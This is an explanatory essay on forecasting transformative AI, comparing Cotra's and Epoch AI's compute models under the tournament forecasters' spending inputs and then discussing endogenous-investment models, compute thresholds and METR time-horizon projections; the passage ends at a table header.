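Cotra's and Epoch AI's models can be rerun with different spending paths. In 2023 Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute did this with the forecasts from the 2022 tournament. With the superforecasters' figures, the median date for transformative AI moves from 2050 to about 2090 in Cotra's model, and from 2036 to 2065 in Epoch AI's Direct Approach. Slower growth in spending is the largest single reason for the later dates in both models.

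### The exercise with Cotra's model

The tournament's forecasters had estimated the cost of the largest AI experiment, the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms, which are most of the inputs that determine how much compute developers can afford. Cotra's model also needs growth rates, which Hadshar inferred from forecasts for two dates because the tournament hadn't asked for them directly. The superforecasters' median cost for the largest experiment rose from $35 million for 2024 to about $300 million for 2050, a doubling time of 8.4 years. The "aggressive" column below combines the cheapest plausible hardware, the highest plausible spending and the fastest plausible algorithmic progress, and the "conservative" column does the reverse.

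| | Cotra | Superforecasters, median | Aggressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run at the start | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Doubling time of spending (years) | 2.5 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 3.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Halving time of compute prices (years) | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
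| Halving time of the compute requirement (years) | 2–3.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Probability by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| Probability by 2070 | about 60% | 35% | – | – |
| Probability by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| Median date | 2050 | about 2090 | about 2065 | after 2100 |

Hadshar gives no default probability for 2070. The 60% in the table comes from drawing a straight line between Cotra's values for 2050 and 2100. For the superforecasters' column, the same method gives 36% for 2070 and the model produced 35%, so the 60% is probably not far off.

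Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution over the compute requirement, her ceiling on FLOP per dollar, her economic growth rate and her spending cap of 1% of GDP. The cap has no effect with the new inputs. At the superforecasters' rate, the largest run costs about $17 billion in 2100, less than a hundredth of what the cap would allow.

The tournament experts' forecasts were about ten times closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, but the results were mostly similar. The exception was the experts' aggressive set of inputs, which gave 51% by 2050 and was the only tournament set to produce a higher probability than Cotra's own.

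### The exercise with the Direct Approach

Here Hadshar replaced the values for the cost of the largest current run, the growth rate of spending and the rate of algorithmic progress. She kept Epoch AI's hardware values because the model uses an estimate of how fast chips will gain from specialisation, while the tournament's hardware forecasts were about retail prices.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
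|---|---|---|---|
| Largest current run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% |
| Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |
| Median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

In this model, the forecasters' inputs mostly delay transformative AI rather than rule it out. The superforecasters' figures lower the probability by 32 percentage points for 2050 but by only 14 for 2100, because hardware and algorithms keep improving while spending grows slowly. At the midpoint of the superforecasters' growth range, the largest training run in 2065 costs about $1.2 billion. That is only two or three times the estimated cost of Grok 4, so nearly all of the progress in this scenario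 comes from four decades of cheaper computation and better algorithms.

### Why the growth rate matters so much

Without a cap, the two spending paths in Cotra's model reach these levels in 2050:

*Cotra: $1 billion × 2<sup>25 ÷ 2.5</sup> ≈ $1 trillion*

*superforecasters: $35 million × 2<sup>25 ÷ 8.4</sup> ≈ $275 million*

Cotra's figure is about 3,700 times the superforecasters'. The different starting points account for a factor of 29, and 25 years of growth at different rates accounts for the remaining factor of 130. Her cap reduces the gap to a factor of about 1,900, or 3.3 orders of magnitude.

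Each tenfold reduction in affordable compute lowers Cotra's probability for 2050 by about six percentage points, so the spending gap alone should lower it by about 20 points. Under the superforecasters' hardware forecasts, a dollar in 2050 buys about a ninth as many operations as under Cotra's, which should lower the probability by another 5 or 6 points. Together, these changes would reduce it from 46% to about 21%, close to the full model's 20%.

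The same rule of thumb shows roughly what each input does when the others stay at Cotra's values:

| Single change to Cotra's inputs | Approximate effect on the probability for 2050 |
|---|---|
| Spending doubles every 8.4 years | −11 points |
| Compute prices halve every 4.1 years | −7 points |
| The largest run starts at $35 million | −7 points |

This agrees with Hadshar's finding that, of the inputs she replaced, the doubling time of spending had the largest effect. It also shows that the superforecasters' much-criticised figure for 2024 has little effect. Starting their path from the cost of Grok 4 would make spending about 11 times higher in every year, after adjusting for inflation, but would raise the probability for 2050 only from 20% to perhaps 26%.

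The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but this hardly affected the result. Halving the compute requirement every 1.6 years instead of every three would add 2.2 orders of magnitude by 2050, which should have recovered about half of what was lost to slower spending and hardware progress. The probabilities also changed little when Hadshar lengthened the superforecasters' halving time to 2.7 years to allow for Cotra's view that progress on a narrow benchmark is easier than progress towards transformative AI. Cotra's limit on total algorithmic progress probably explains both results, because faster progress reaches the limit sooner and then stops.

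Hadshar tested the Direct Approach by changing one input at a time. Growth in spending had the largest effect, the rate of algorithmic progress had nearly as large an effect, and the cost of the current largest run made very little difference. The first two effects were probably close because the changes to those inputs were similar in size. Replacing Epoch AI's spending growth with the superforecasters' removes about 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, and using their slower algorithmic progress removes about 0.19, after the model's usual discount for applying results from image recognition to other kinds of AI. Algorithmic progress has a limit in this model too, so slowing it has a smaller long-run effect than the yearly figure implies.

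### How well do the forecasts fit the models?

None of the tournament's questions exactly matched the models' inputs. The hardware question was about the retail price of a widely used processor, but large developers pay less. The algorithms question was about image classification and stopped at 2030, but the exercise with Cotra's model applies the resulting rate until 2100. The spending question included unreleased runs, which Cotra expected to be the most expensive, but forecasters did not mention such runs in their explanations.

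A single growth rate also misses the slowdown in the superforecasters' forecast. Their median for 2030 was $100 million, so they expected spending to double in about four years and then grow at less than 6% a year from 2030 to 2050. The constant rate puts the 2030 run at only $57 million. After 2050 it is too high, because Hadshar extrapolates an average that includes the fast early years. Continuing the slower rate would give a run of about $5 billion in 2100 instead of $17 billion, but this would lower the final probability by only three or four points.

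The ranges in the Direct Approach exercise are harder to compare. Epoch AI's is an 80% interval based on measurements of past growth, whereas the forecasters' range of growth rates understates their uncertainty. The two ranges for spending do not overlap. This is good evidence that the forecasters expected growth to slow sharply, but it doesn't mean they considered Epoch AI's rates almost impossible.

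Few people stand behind these numbers. About 31 superforecasters answered each of the relevant questions, and between 14 and 21 experts did.

A more serious limitation is that the tournament had no question about the compute requirement. Hadshar warns that Cotra's results are very sensitive to this requirement, and that if it were low enough, even the superforecasters' spending figures would be compatible with very short timelines. One reader of her comparison replied that the median came out around 2030 when they used a requirement distribution they found reasonable and left Cotra's other inputs unchanged. Hadshar agreed that spending might hardly matter in that case. With Cotra's own requirement distribution, though, using the tournament's inputs delays the forecast by about 40 years.

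Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* varied two guesses in the Direct Approach and found that the requirement depends heavily on both: the length of text that has to pass for human work, and how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal one. According to Epoch's *Direct Approach interactive model*, the second is perhaps the most subjective number in the model. A poll of Epoch's staff put it at about 53, with a 15th percentile of 10 and an 85th percentile of 290.

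Suppose the true value is ten times lower than the central guess. The AI would then have to imitate human text with a tenth of the error. In the scaling law that Epoch uses, error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.154, so this would take

*1 ÷ 0.154 ≈ 6.5 orders of magnitude*

more compute. Epoch shrinks such differences by two sevenths, because its method gives an upper bound on the requirement, which leaves about 4.6. One uncertain guess about human judges can therefore matter more than a 3,700-fold disagreement about spending.

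### Epoch's revision of its own figure

Epoch changed the defaults used in Hadshar's comparison two months after she published it. In October 2023, it raised its range for spending growth from 34–91% a year to 146–246%, switching from the trend for the very largest training runs to the trend for all significant runs in its data.

This revision changed the midpoint by 0.26 orders of magnitude a year, more than the 0.17 that separated the old default from the superforecasters' figure. So a modeller's choice of which past runs to include can matter as much as the choice between modellers' and forecasters' figures. The revised model has a median date of 2029 and gives probabilities of 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. Epoch raised its estimate of algorithmic progress at the same time, and its technical appendix still lists the old rate of spending growth, so one can't attribute the whole shift to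 spending.

The higher growth rate has been more accurate so far. Starting from $60 million in 2023, the new midpoint puts the cost of the largest training run in 2025 at about $510 million, close to Grok 4's estimated $490 million, while the old midpoint puts it at about $150 million. But the new midpoint also implies a run costing around $1.5 billion in 2026, and nobody has published evidence of one that expensive. A close match in one year is weak support for assuming that costs will triple annually into the 2030s.

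### Hadshar's own assessment

Hadshar also gave her own view on which inputs to Cotra's model are more plausible. She based it on the arguments each side had offered, without doing independent research, and noted that her work for the Forecasting Research Institute might bias her.

She mostly sided with Cotra on spending. The cost of GPT-4 had already exceeded the superforecasters' figure for 2024, even though they forecast well after Cotra did, and their numbers for 2030 looked wrong too. Because they had missed the near future so badly, she saw little reason to trust their growth rate to 2050 and was inclined to ignore it.

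Hadshar nevertheless thought Cotra's spending path was somewhat too steep. A company that saw a clear prospect of building a transformative model would spend heavily, but this seemed to her an upper limit rather than a typical case. The comparison with the Manhattan Project and Apollo also seemed to her an upper limit, since governments might never get involved and a private company could spend 1% of national output only if wealth became very concentrated. She therefore lengthened the doubling time from 2.5 years to three. She chose a starting cost of $650 million, which she described as a somewhat arbitrary midpoint between Cotra's conservative and central figures.

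Her starting cost has turned out closer to Grok 4's than Cotra's or the superforecasters' did. Her growth rate of about 26% a year looks slow, given that the record cost has roughly doubled each year since GPT-4. With her preferred inputs, the model gives about 53% by 2050, slightly above Cotra's original 46%. But she also assumed about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per dollar in 2025, several times what Grok 4 seems to have achieved. Correcting that would lower her result to a little under 50%. She did not present 53% as her own forecast, partly because she had formed no view on the compute requirement.

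It seems reasonable to give the tournament's growth rate some weight in the conservative scenario and little in the central one. A forecaster can be wrong about an unannounced training run and still be right that spending will slow down in the 2030s. But the rate comes from the forecasters' own estimates for 2024 and 2050, and many of them reached the 2050 figure by applying a modest multiplier to a current cost that was already out of date.

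### Why did the forecasters think transformative AI so unlikely?

After the tournament, the institute asked participants directly about transformative AI by 2070. The median superforecaster gave it a 3.75% chance and the median expert 16%. With the same groups' inputs, the Direct Approach gives 53% for superforecasters and 65% for experts. Hadshar checked whether the gap arose because the people who answered the final survey had different views on the inputs, but the model's results for them were almost the same as for the full groups.

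One explanation is that the forecasters' answers are inconsistent, and some clearly are. The survey defined transformative AI as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. When it asked for the chance of such growth by 2100, the median was 3% for superforecasters and 10% for experts. Both are lower than the same group's probability of transformative AI by 2070, but the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070. Similarly, about 26% of superforecasters gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) at least an even chance by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072.

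These contradictions are too small to explain a gap between 3.75% and 53%. The definitions explain more of it. In the models, transformative AI arrives once developers can afford enough compute. The survey asked for economic growth roughly twice as fast as in the world economy's best years. Between the two lies AGI, which the survey defined mainly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour. The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. Treating the medians as one person's beliefs, which is only a rough guide, the steps are

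*13% ÷ 53% ≈ 25%*

*3.75% ÷ 13% ≈ 29%.*

Such a person puts the chance that enough compute would lead to AGI by 2070 at about a quarter, and the chance that AGI would lead to explosive growth by then at a little less than a third. Anyone who holds the first view has rejected the main assumption of the Direct Approach, though the two views are consistent with each other and many economists would find the second unremarkable. Based on the tournament's discussions, Hadshar also thought participants were unlikely to accept either model.

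The superforecasters' answers about AGI depended greatly on how the question was worded. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports another question, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. Cotra's model with superforecaster inputs gives about 20% and 60% for the same years, so the forecasters' direct answer was about the same as the model's for 2050 and higher for 2100. The 3.75% alone therefore doesn't show that they expected AI to stagnate.

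The gap also casts doubt on using a spending forecast made under one set of beliefs in a model that assumes another. Someone who thinks large training runs will probably not lead to AGI has little reason to predict that companies will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one. Her forecast mostly describes futures in which AI disappoints investors, but the models require an estimate of what developers would spend if AI kept getting closer to transforming the economy. Putting the superforecasters' figures into the Direct Approach produces the strange result that in 2065 a $1.2 billion training run is about to transform the world economy, yet nobody has offered $10 billion to reach that point sooner.

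## What if investment responds to AI progress?

Investment is exogenous in Cotra's model and the Direct Approach, meaning that spending does not depend on what AI has achieved. Investment is endogenous when a model calculates spending from what AI earns or could earn.

The case for treating investment as endogenous is that investment and AI progress reinforce each other. Better AI can do more paid work, which raises the return on owning it. Higher returns attract investment, which developers spend on chips and research that make AI better. The feedback also works in reverse, since disappointing systems drive away investment that might have improved them.

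### Which links have researchers measured?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects estimates for most parts of the loop. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| More training compute improves AI | About 15 index points for each tenfold increase |
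| Research improves algorithms | The compute needed for a given result falls to about a third each year, while research staff and chips roughly triple |
| Better AI brings in revenue | AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year |
| Better AI raises world output | Little direct evidence; nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives report no effect on their firm's productivity or employment so far |
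| Better AI attracts investors | No credible estimate |

Investors' expectations matter most here, because developers pay for much of their compute with investors' money rather than revenue. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) gives the expectation of human-level AI as a reason for money to flow into the industry. Korinek also infers past spending growth from compute. Every two years, training compute rose about 16-fold and chips became twice as efficient, so spending must have risen about 8-fold, or nearly threefold a year. We can't tell from this estimate how much of the spending was a response to progress, because spending and capability rose together and either could have been driving the other.

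Revenue is also an incomplete measure of what AI is worth. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people said how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers suggest that users gain substantially more than AI companies earn. Investors respond mainly to the benefits they can collect as returns, so the feedback loop between AI progress and private investment is weaker than it would be if they responded to the total benefits.

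### Davidson's model: investors wake up

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, the 2023 Open Philanthropy report that extends Cotra's framework, uses a fairly simple model in which spending grows at one rate while AI has little economic effect. Once AI can do a noticeable share of people's work, investors recognise its value and spending grows faster, until it reaches a ceiling set as a share of the economy. Some of the money also speeds up research on hardware and algorithms.

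The length of the transition depends on what Davidson calls the FLOP gap. This is the number of orders of magnitude between the training compute at which AI starts to matter economically and the compute at which it can do everything. The following example assumes a gap of six orders of magnitude, with algorithms improving by 0.40 orders of magnitude a year and FLOP per dollar by 0.15. These illustrative inputs are not Davidson's.

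| What happens once AI starts to matter | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing by 32% a year, as in Cotra's model | 9.0 |
| Spending triples each year without limit | 5.8 |
| Spending triples each year until it has risen 100-fold, then stays flat | 7.3 |
| The same, and hardware and algorithms also improve 50% faster | 4.9 |

The ceiling cuts the time saved by faster spending nearly in half. Faster research then saves more time than the extra spending on training did, so a model in which investment affects only the size of training runs could miss most of the acceleration.

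The effect of research spending is uncertain. Using data on graphics chips sold between 2006 and 2022, Davidson estimated that if hardware research effort grows by 1% a year, computation per dollar eventually grows by about 5.2% a year, with a range of 4.3% to 7.1%.

Because the investment response begins only once AI is useful, it does little to make the first useful systems arrive sooner and mainly shortens the time between those systems and full automation. Investors who saw further ahead would start earlier, and the next model considers the extreme case of such foresight.

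### GATE: a planner chooses the investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model of the world economy whose name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. In place of investors, it has a single benevolent planner who decides each year how to divide the world's output:

*output = consumption + compute hardware + hardware research + software research + other capital.*

The planner wants people to consume as much as possible over time, counting later consumption for less. In symbols, the planner maximises

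*the sum over all years t of e<sup>−(β − g)t</sup> × (c<sup>1 − η</sup> − 1) ÷ (1 − η),*

where *c* is consumption per person and *g* is population growth. The discount rate *β* is 5% a year by default. The parameter *η*, which is 1.45, sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people become richer.

These preferences limit investment. In a standard growth model, the planner will give up consumption today only for a yearly return of at least *β* plus *η* times the growth rate of consumption. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year, the required return is about 8%. If AI makes it grow by 20% a year, the required return rises to 34%, because people who are about to become rich have less reason to save.

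Buying compute also becomes more expensive when the planner tries to do it quickly. Let *Q* be the existing stock of compute, in FLOP per year, and *H* the yearly FLOP that one dollar of hardware provides. Let *x* be the new compute added in a year as a fraction of the stock. The cost is then

*I<sub>Q</sub> = (Q ÷ (χ × a × H)) × ((1 + a × x)<sup>χ</sup> − 1).*

The exponent *χ* is 4 by default and the adjustment time *a* is two years, roughly how long it takes to get a new chip factory into production. For very small additions, the formula gives the ordinary price of the hardware. Adding compute equal to the whole existing stock in one year costs

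*((1 + 2 × 1)<sup>4</sup> − 1) ÷ (4 × 2 × 1) = 10 times*

the ordinary price. About 30% of the stock wears out or fails each year, so the planner has to pay for replacements as well.

The model begins in 2025 with compute investment of $200 billion a year, based on what major AI firms spent in 2024. A dollar buys 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP a year, so at the ordinary price this sum would buy 2 × 10<sup>29</sup>. The default for compute available to run AI systems is 10<sup>28</sup>, a twentieth of that. If this is the starting stock, the formula becomes

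*20 = ((1 + 2x)<sup>4</sup> − 1) ÷ 8,*

which gives *x* ≈ 1.28. After depreciation, the stock grows at a rate that would multiply it by about 2.7 in a year, close to the growth in AI computing power that Epoch AI has observed since 2024.

*GATE* allows exponents from 3 to 5. The next table changes only the exponent and keeps spending at $200 billion.

| Cost exponent | New compute in a year, relative to the starting stock | Growth in the stock if that pace lasts a year |
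|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.97 | 5.3 times |
| 4 | 1.28 | 2.7 times |
| 5 | 0.94 | 1.9 times |

The paper chose the exponent by judgement, on the grounds that the supply chain for chips is much harder to expand than that for ordinary capital. But raising the exponent by one reduces what the same money buys by about a quarter, and lowering it by one increases what the money buys by about half.

Research makes the compute more productive by improving hardware and software efficiency, which initially grow by 27.5% and 70% a year. The growth rate of each depends on research spending raised to the power 0.14, so doubling spending raises the rate by only a tenth. Progress also gets harder as efficiency improves. After a tenfold improvement in software, the same spending produces less than half the growth rate it did before. Software improvements apply to every chip already running, while hardware improvements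 help only when someone buys new chips.

### From compute to automated tasks and output

The planner divides effective compute between training, which determines which tasks AI can do, and inference, which determines how much of that work it does. AI can do 10% of the economy's tasks at the start. Under the default settings, it can do all of them after a training run of 10<sup>36.5</sup> effective FLOP, a figure taken from Cotra's work. That share starts to rise at about 10<sup>30.6</sup> effective FLOP, and each tenfold increase in training compute from there automates roughly another 15% of tasks.

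Inference compute can substitute for some training compute, a tradeoff that neither Cotra's model nor the Direct Approach represents directly. Under the defaults, using 100 times more inference compute is equivalent to using 10 times more training compute. Inference compute can be increased by a factor of at most 100,000, which is equivalent to a training run about 300 times as large.

The model converts the remaining compute into "digital workers", the number of people needed to do the same work. Replacing one person on the easiest task takes 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a year, an estimate based on software that reads printed characters. The hardest task takes 10<sup>24</sup>. The initial 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP a year could supply ten trillion digital workers for the easiest task but only 10,000 for the hardest, compared with 3.6 billion human workers.

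Output depends on labour and capital, with tasks as complements. A factory with unlimited design work still needs people to do whatever AI can't. With the default parameters, and with unlimited digital workers on every automated task but no additional capital, output compares with an economy without automation as follows:

| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers leave the workforce | Displaced workers move to other tasks |
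|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 3.1 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 45 times |

In the middle column, automating the first half of all tasks doubles output, and automating most of the rest multiplies it by another five. Because the largest returns come late, a planner who knows this will invest heavily long before AI has paid for itself, whereas an investor who looks only at current revenue will not.

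### An investment of $25 trillion

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in simulations the optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 23% of the model's initial world output. The world saves about 27% of its output, so that much investment would take up around five sixths of all savings.

Actual spending was far lower than this. Five hyperscalers spent nearly half a trillion dollars on everything in 2025, a fiftieth as much. Goldman Sachs forecasts worldwide AI investment of $1.8 trillion in 2027, about a fourteenth as much. Epoch AI makes its own comparison with Stargate's $500 billion and concludes that the world could be underinvesting in AI by much more than Epoch's researchers had thought.

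The adjustment costs make the figure stranger. If the planner spent all $25 trillion on hardware in the first year, the earlier calculation gives *x* ≈ 5.4, so the planner would be spending 125 times as much money for about 4.3 times as much new compute. The planner presumably accepts this because automation multiplies output so much that even a short delay would forfeit a lot of output. A company could not justify the spending this way, since most of the extra output would go to other people.

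The $25 trillion figure therefore failed immediately as a forecast of investment, though it was never clear that it should count as one. The paper describes the planner's solution as a benchmark for an economy with few frictions, which might be a reasonable forecast if the important markets turn out to be competitive. The simulation is better evidence about incentives than about actual investment. If its assumptions are even roughly right, investors who came to believe them would have reason to spend far more than they do now, and an extrapolation from past spending would miss the change.

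### Does the planner know too much?

In the basic version of *GATE*, the planner knows exactly how much compute will automate each task. Real investors may doubt that full automation is possible, so an optional setting has the planner consider several possible relationships between compute and automation (five by default). These look identical at first, but all except one level off before AI can do every task. The planner rules them out one by one as training runs grow, and invests more cautiously in the meantime.

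This answers part of the objection. The planner can fear that AI will stall, but AI never stalls in the simulation, because the true relationship always ends in full automation. The simulation can therefore show how doubt delays investment, but not what happens if AI does stall.

A second setting accounts for benefits that investors can't capture. The planner acts as though research were less productive than it is, by a factor of eight by default, and sticks to the resulting plan even when research turns out better than expected. This lowers spending on hardware and software research. The planner's incentive to buy chips stays mostly the same, although a private buyer would capture only part of the benefit of chips too.

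Neither setting covers a financial crisis. The model has no interest rates or competing firms, and its planner, who owns the whole economy, cannot run out of cash or default on a loan. Its costs of rapid expansion come from factories and supply chains. It omits the limits on debt and cash flow discussed earlier for the current boom, and the possibility that investors lose confidence and halt projects that would later have been profitable. A crash could interrupt the loop for several years even if every technological assumption were correct.

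The paper's compute requirement for full automation ranges from 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup> effective FLOP. Because the paper defines the FLOP gap as a fraction of the distance still to go, the point at which further automation starts ranges from about 10<sup>29</sup> to 10<sup>32.6</sup>. Endogenous investment increases the effect of this uncertainty, because a low requirement also gives the planner an earlier reason to spend.

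Epoch AI replies to critics that no single model will include every bottleneck, and that adding more until growth looks normal risks forcing the answer one wanted. That is a fair point, but financing is a basic constraint for a model whose main result is a sum of money, and the gap between $25 trillion and actual spending is a good reason to add it. The model also omits AI's effect on research outside computing, and including that would raise the returns to investment further.

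### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Researchers have recently tried to use data to estimate the feedback, instead of assuming an ideal planner. Cunningham and colleagues look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers, stopped growing. They describe each link in a feedback loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%, and multiply the elasticities around the loop to get its strength. Progress accelerates if the total is above one and fades if it is below.

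Their calibration leaves investment out and covers only the loop in which AI helps to improve algorithms:

*return to research × research gain per index point × 6.5 > 1.*

The return to research is assumed to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year. The slope relating capability to compute is 6.5. With these values, the condition requires each additional index point to make research at least 15% more productive.

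To see whether it does, they compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff more recently reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That implies

*4<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 1.09,*

or 9% per point, well short of 15%. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point.

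Experiments on AI's ability to improve algorithms have also given modest results so far. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, METR gave six AI models a public challenge to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and in the later stages each further 1% cost very roughly $2,500. The AI models could spend up to $10,000 each but made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such a system to a robot that helps with a harvest. If the robot can reach only the low fruit, it contributes a lot at first and then very little.

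The trend points the other way. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that its researchers now find AI much more useful. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration very loose and says they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Adding investment makes the threshold easier to reach. Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition for the combined loops but leave its estimation to future work. A simplified version, which omits data and the compute used for research, is

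*6.5 × (research gain per point + budget gain per point) > 1,*

where the second gain is how much more money developers have for compute after their AI improves by one point. The two gains together have to exceed about 15%. If research gains 9%, budgets need to gain a little over 6%. If research gains 4%, they need 11%.

Revenue offers a crude estimate of the budget gain. It has been tripling each year, and the 16 points took at most a year and a half, so revenue rose by no more than about 10% per point. That could put the combined loops above the threshold if we use Anthropic's figure for research productivity, but would leave them just below it if we use the figure from METR's survey. Some of the revenue growth also came from companies finding new customers for the AI they already had, rather than from better models. The data are therefore compatible with the loops being above or below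 the threshold, and the strength of the investment response could determine which.

Even a self-sustaining investment loop would probably be slower than one inside a developer's research department, because it has to pass through customers, lenders and chip factories. Under GATE's defaults, raising initial compute spending by 1% increases that year's purchases by only about a third of 1%.

One of the two loops might also speed up without the other. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI could become excellent at speeding up its own training while remaining mediocre at most paid work. Its benchmark scores would then rise without the revenue that investors are waiting for.

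Research on algorithms suggests that AI progress would still require investment. Many algorithmic improvements save a larger share of compute in big training runs than in small ones. In an extreme case, a new algorithm helps only if the developer has enough training compute to exploit it, and capability stops rising soon after compute does. Even if an AI invented better algorithms every week, someone would then still have to pay for a larger data centre before capability could rise much further.

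## How do near-term forecasts of compute and capability use spending projections?

Forecasters who look only a few years ahead usually take projected spending as given and estimate what it will buy. Some use it to predict how many large models developers will train, and others to predict how quickly AI will learn to do longer tasks or take over programming. They all assume that spending buys compute at a fairly predictable rate. Those who forecast capability also assume that more compute leads to progress, which is harder to show.

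### How many models will exceed a compute threshold?

The European Union's AI Act uses a training compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risks". A regulator with such a rule needs to know how many models will exceed the threshold, because that determines how many staff it needs and whether the rule still identifies only the most powerful systems.

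Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from what the hardware for the largest training run costs to buy. The compute of that run is

*(hardware cost ÷ price per chip) × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × length of the run.*

An Nvidia H100, with its server and network connections, costs about $34,000, the middle of Epoch AI's range. A $1 billion cluster therefore has about 29,000 chips. If each runs at 40% of its peak speed for 100 days, the cluster performs about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

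Each year in the median scenario, investment roughly triples, a dollar of hardware provides 1.3 times as much computation, and training runs get 13% longer. The largest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. By then, each dollar of hardware buys about ten times as much training compute as in the H100 example, partly because training runs are longer, so the largest run reaches about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP.

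The next step is to divide compute among models. Epoch AI took its database of notable models from 2010 to 2024 and expressed each model's training compute as a fraction of that used in the largest training run at the time. It adjusted this distribution to match a separate forecast of how many models will come within a factor of ten of the largest. It then drew a random sample for each future year, with the number of models growing by 18% annually, and counted those above each threshold. In the median scenario, all the sampled models together use about five times as much compute as the largest one.

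| Start of year | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, median scenario | Conservative and aggressive scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | – |
| 2027 | about 30 | about 10 and 80 |
| 2028 | 80 | – |
| 2030 | 235 | 61 and 528 |

The scenarios for 2030 assume that the largest cluster costs $30 billion, $200 billion or $1 trillion. The number of models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP depends less on this difference in spending than on the total number of models and how developers spread compute among them. By 2030, hardware costing about $100 million would be enough for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and many developers could afford that even if the largest clusters stopped growing. Investment matters more for higher thresholds. The first models above 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP appear in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median and 2029 in the conservative one.

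A regulator could keep the number of covered models manageable by setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, which would cover about 11 new models in 2030. But it would then stop covering models as capable as those it now considers risky. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of between 19 and about 4,000, so a model at a fixed threshold in 2030 could be far more capable than one at the same threshold in 2025.

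The counts are probably too low for some regulatory purposes. They exclude models that Epoch AI doesn't consider notable, and all versions built from one original training run count as a single model. A regulator that assesses each version separately would have more models to assess than the table shows.

### From compute growth to time horizons

The length of the tasks that AI can complete is a more direct measure of capability. METR estimates the time horizon of AI models, which is how long skilled humans take to do the software tasks that the models complete at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what would happen to that trend if compute grew more slowly.

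In their model, the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by the algorithmic gain *A*. If 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by *γ*%, then

*growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).*

These are logarithmic growth rates, so something that quadruples each year grows at twice the rate of something that doubles.

The important assumption is about where better algorithms come from. Developers find them by running experiments, which take compute *E*, and the easiest improvements come first:

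*growth of A = constant × E<sup>λ</sup> ÷ A<sup>β</sup>.*

For *A* to grow at a steady rate, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast. This happens when the growth of *A* is *λ/β* times the growth of *E*. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate *g*, the result is

*growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.*

Whitfill and colleagues argue that *γ* has been constant, since both compute and the time horizon have grown at steady rates. If *γ* remains constant, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute.

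Their estimates are *γ* = 0.454 and, for OpenAI, *λ/β* = 0.95, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. If compute has been quadrupling each year, the time horizon should double every 6.8 months, close to the measured trend. If the growth rate of compute halves, so that compute only doubles each year, the horizon should take 13.6 months to double. The table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from one hour to one working month, or about 167 hours, under different assumptions about algorithms.

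| Compute growth and algorithmic progress | Doubling time of the horizon | One hour to one month |
|---|---|---|
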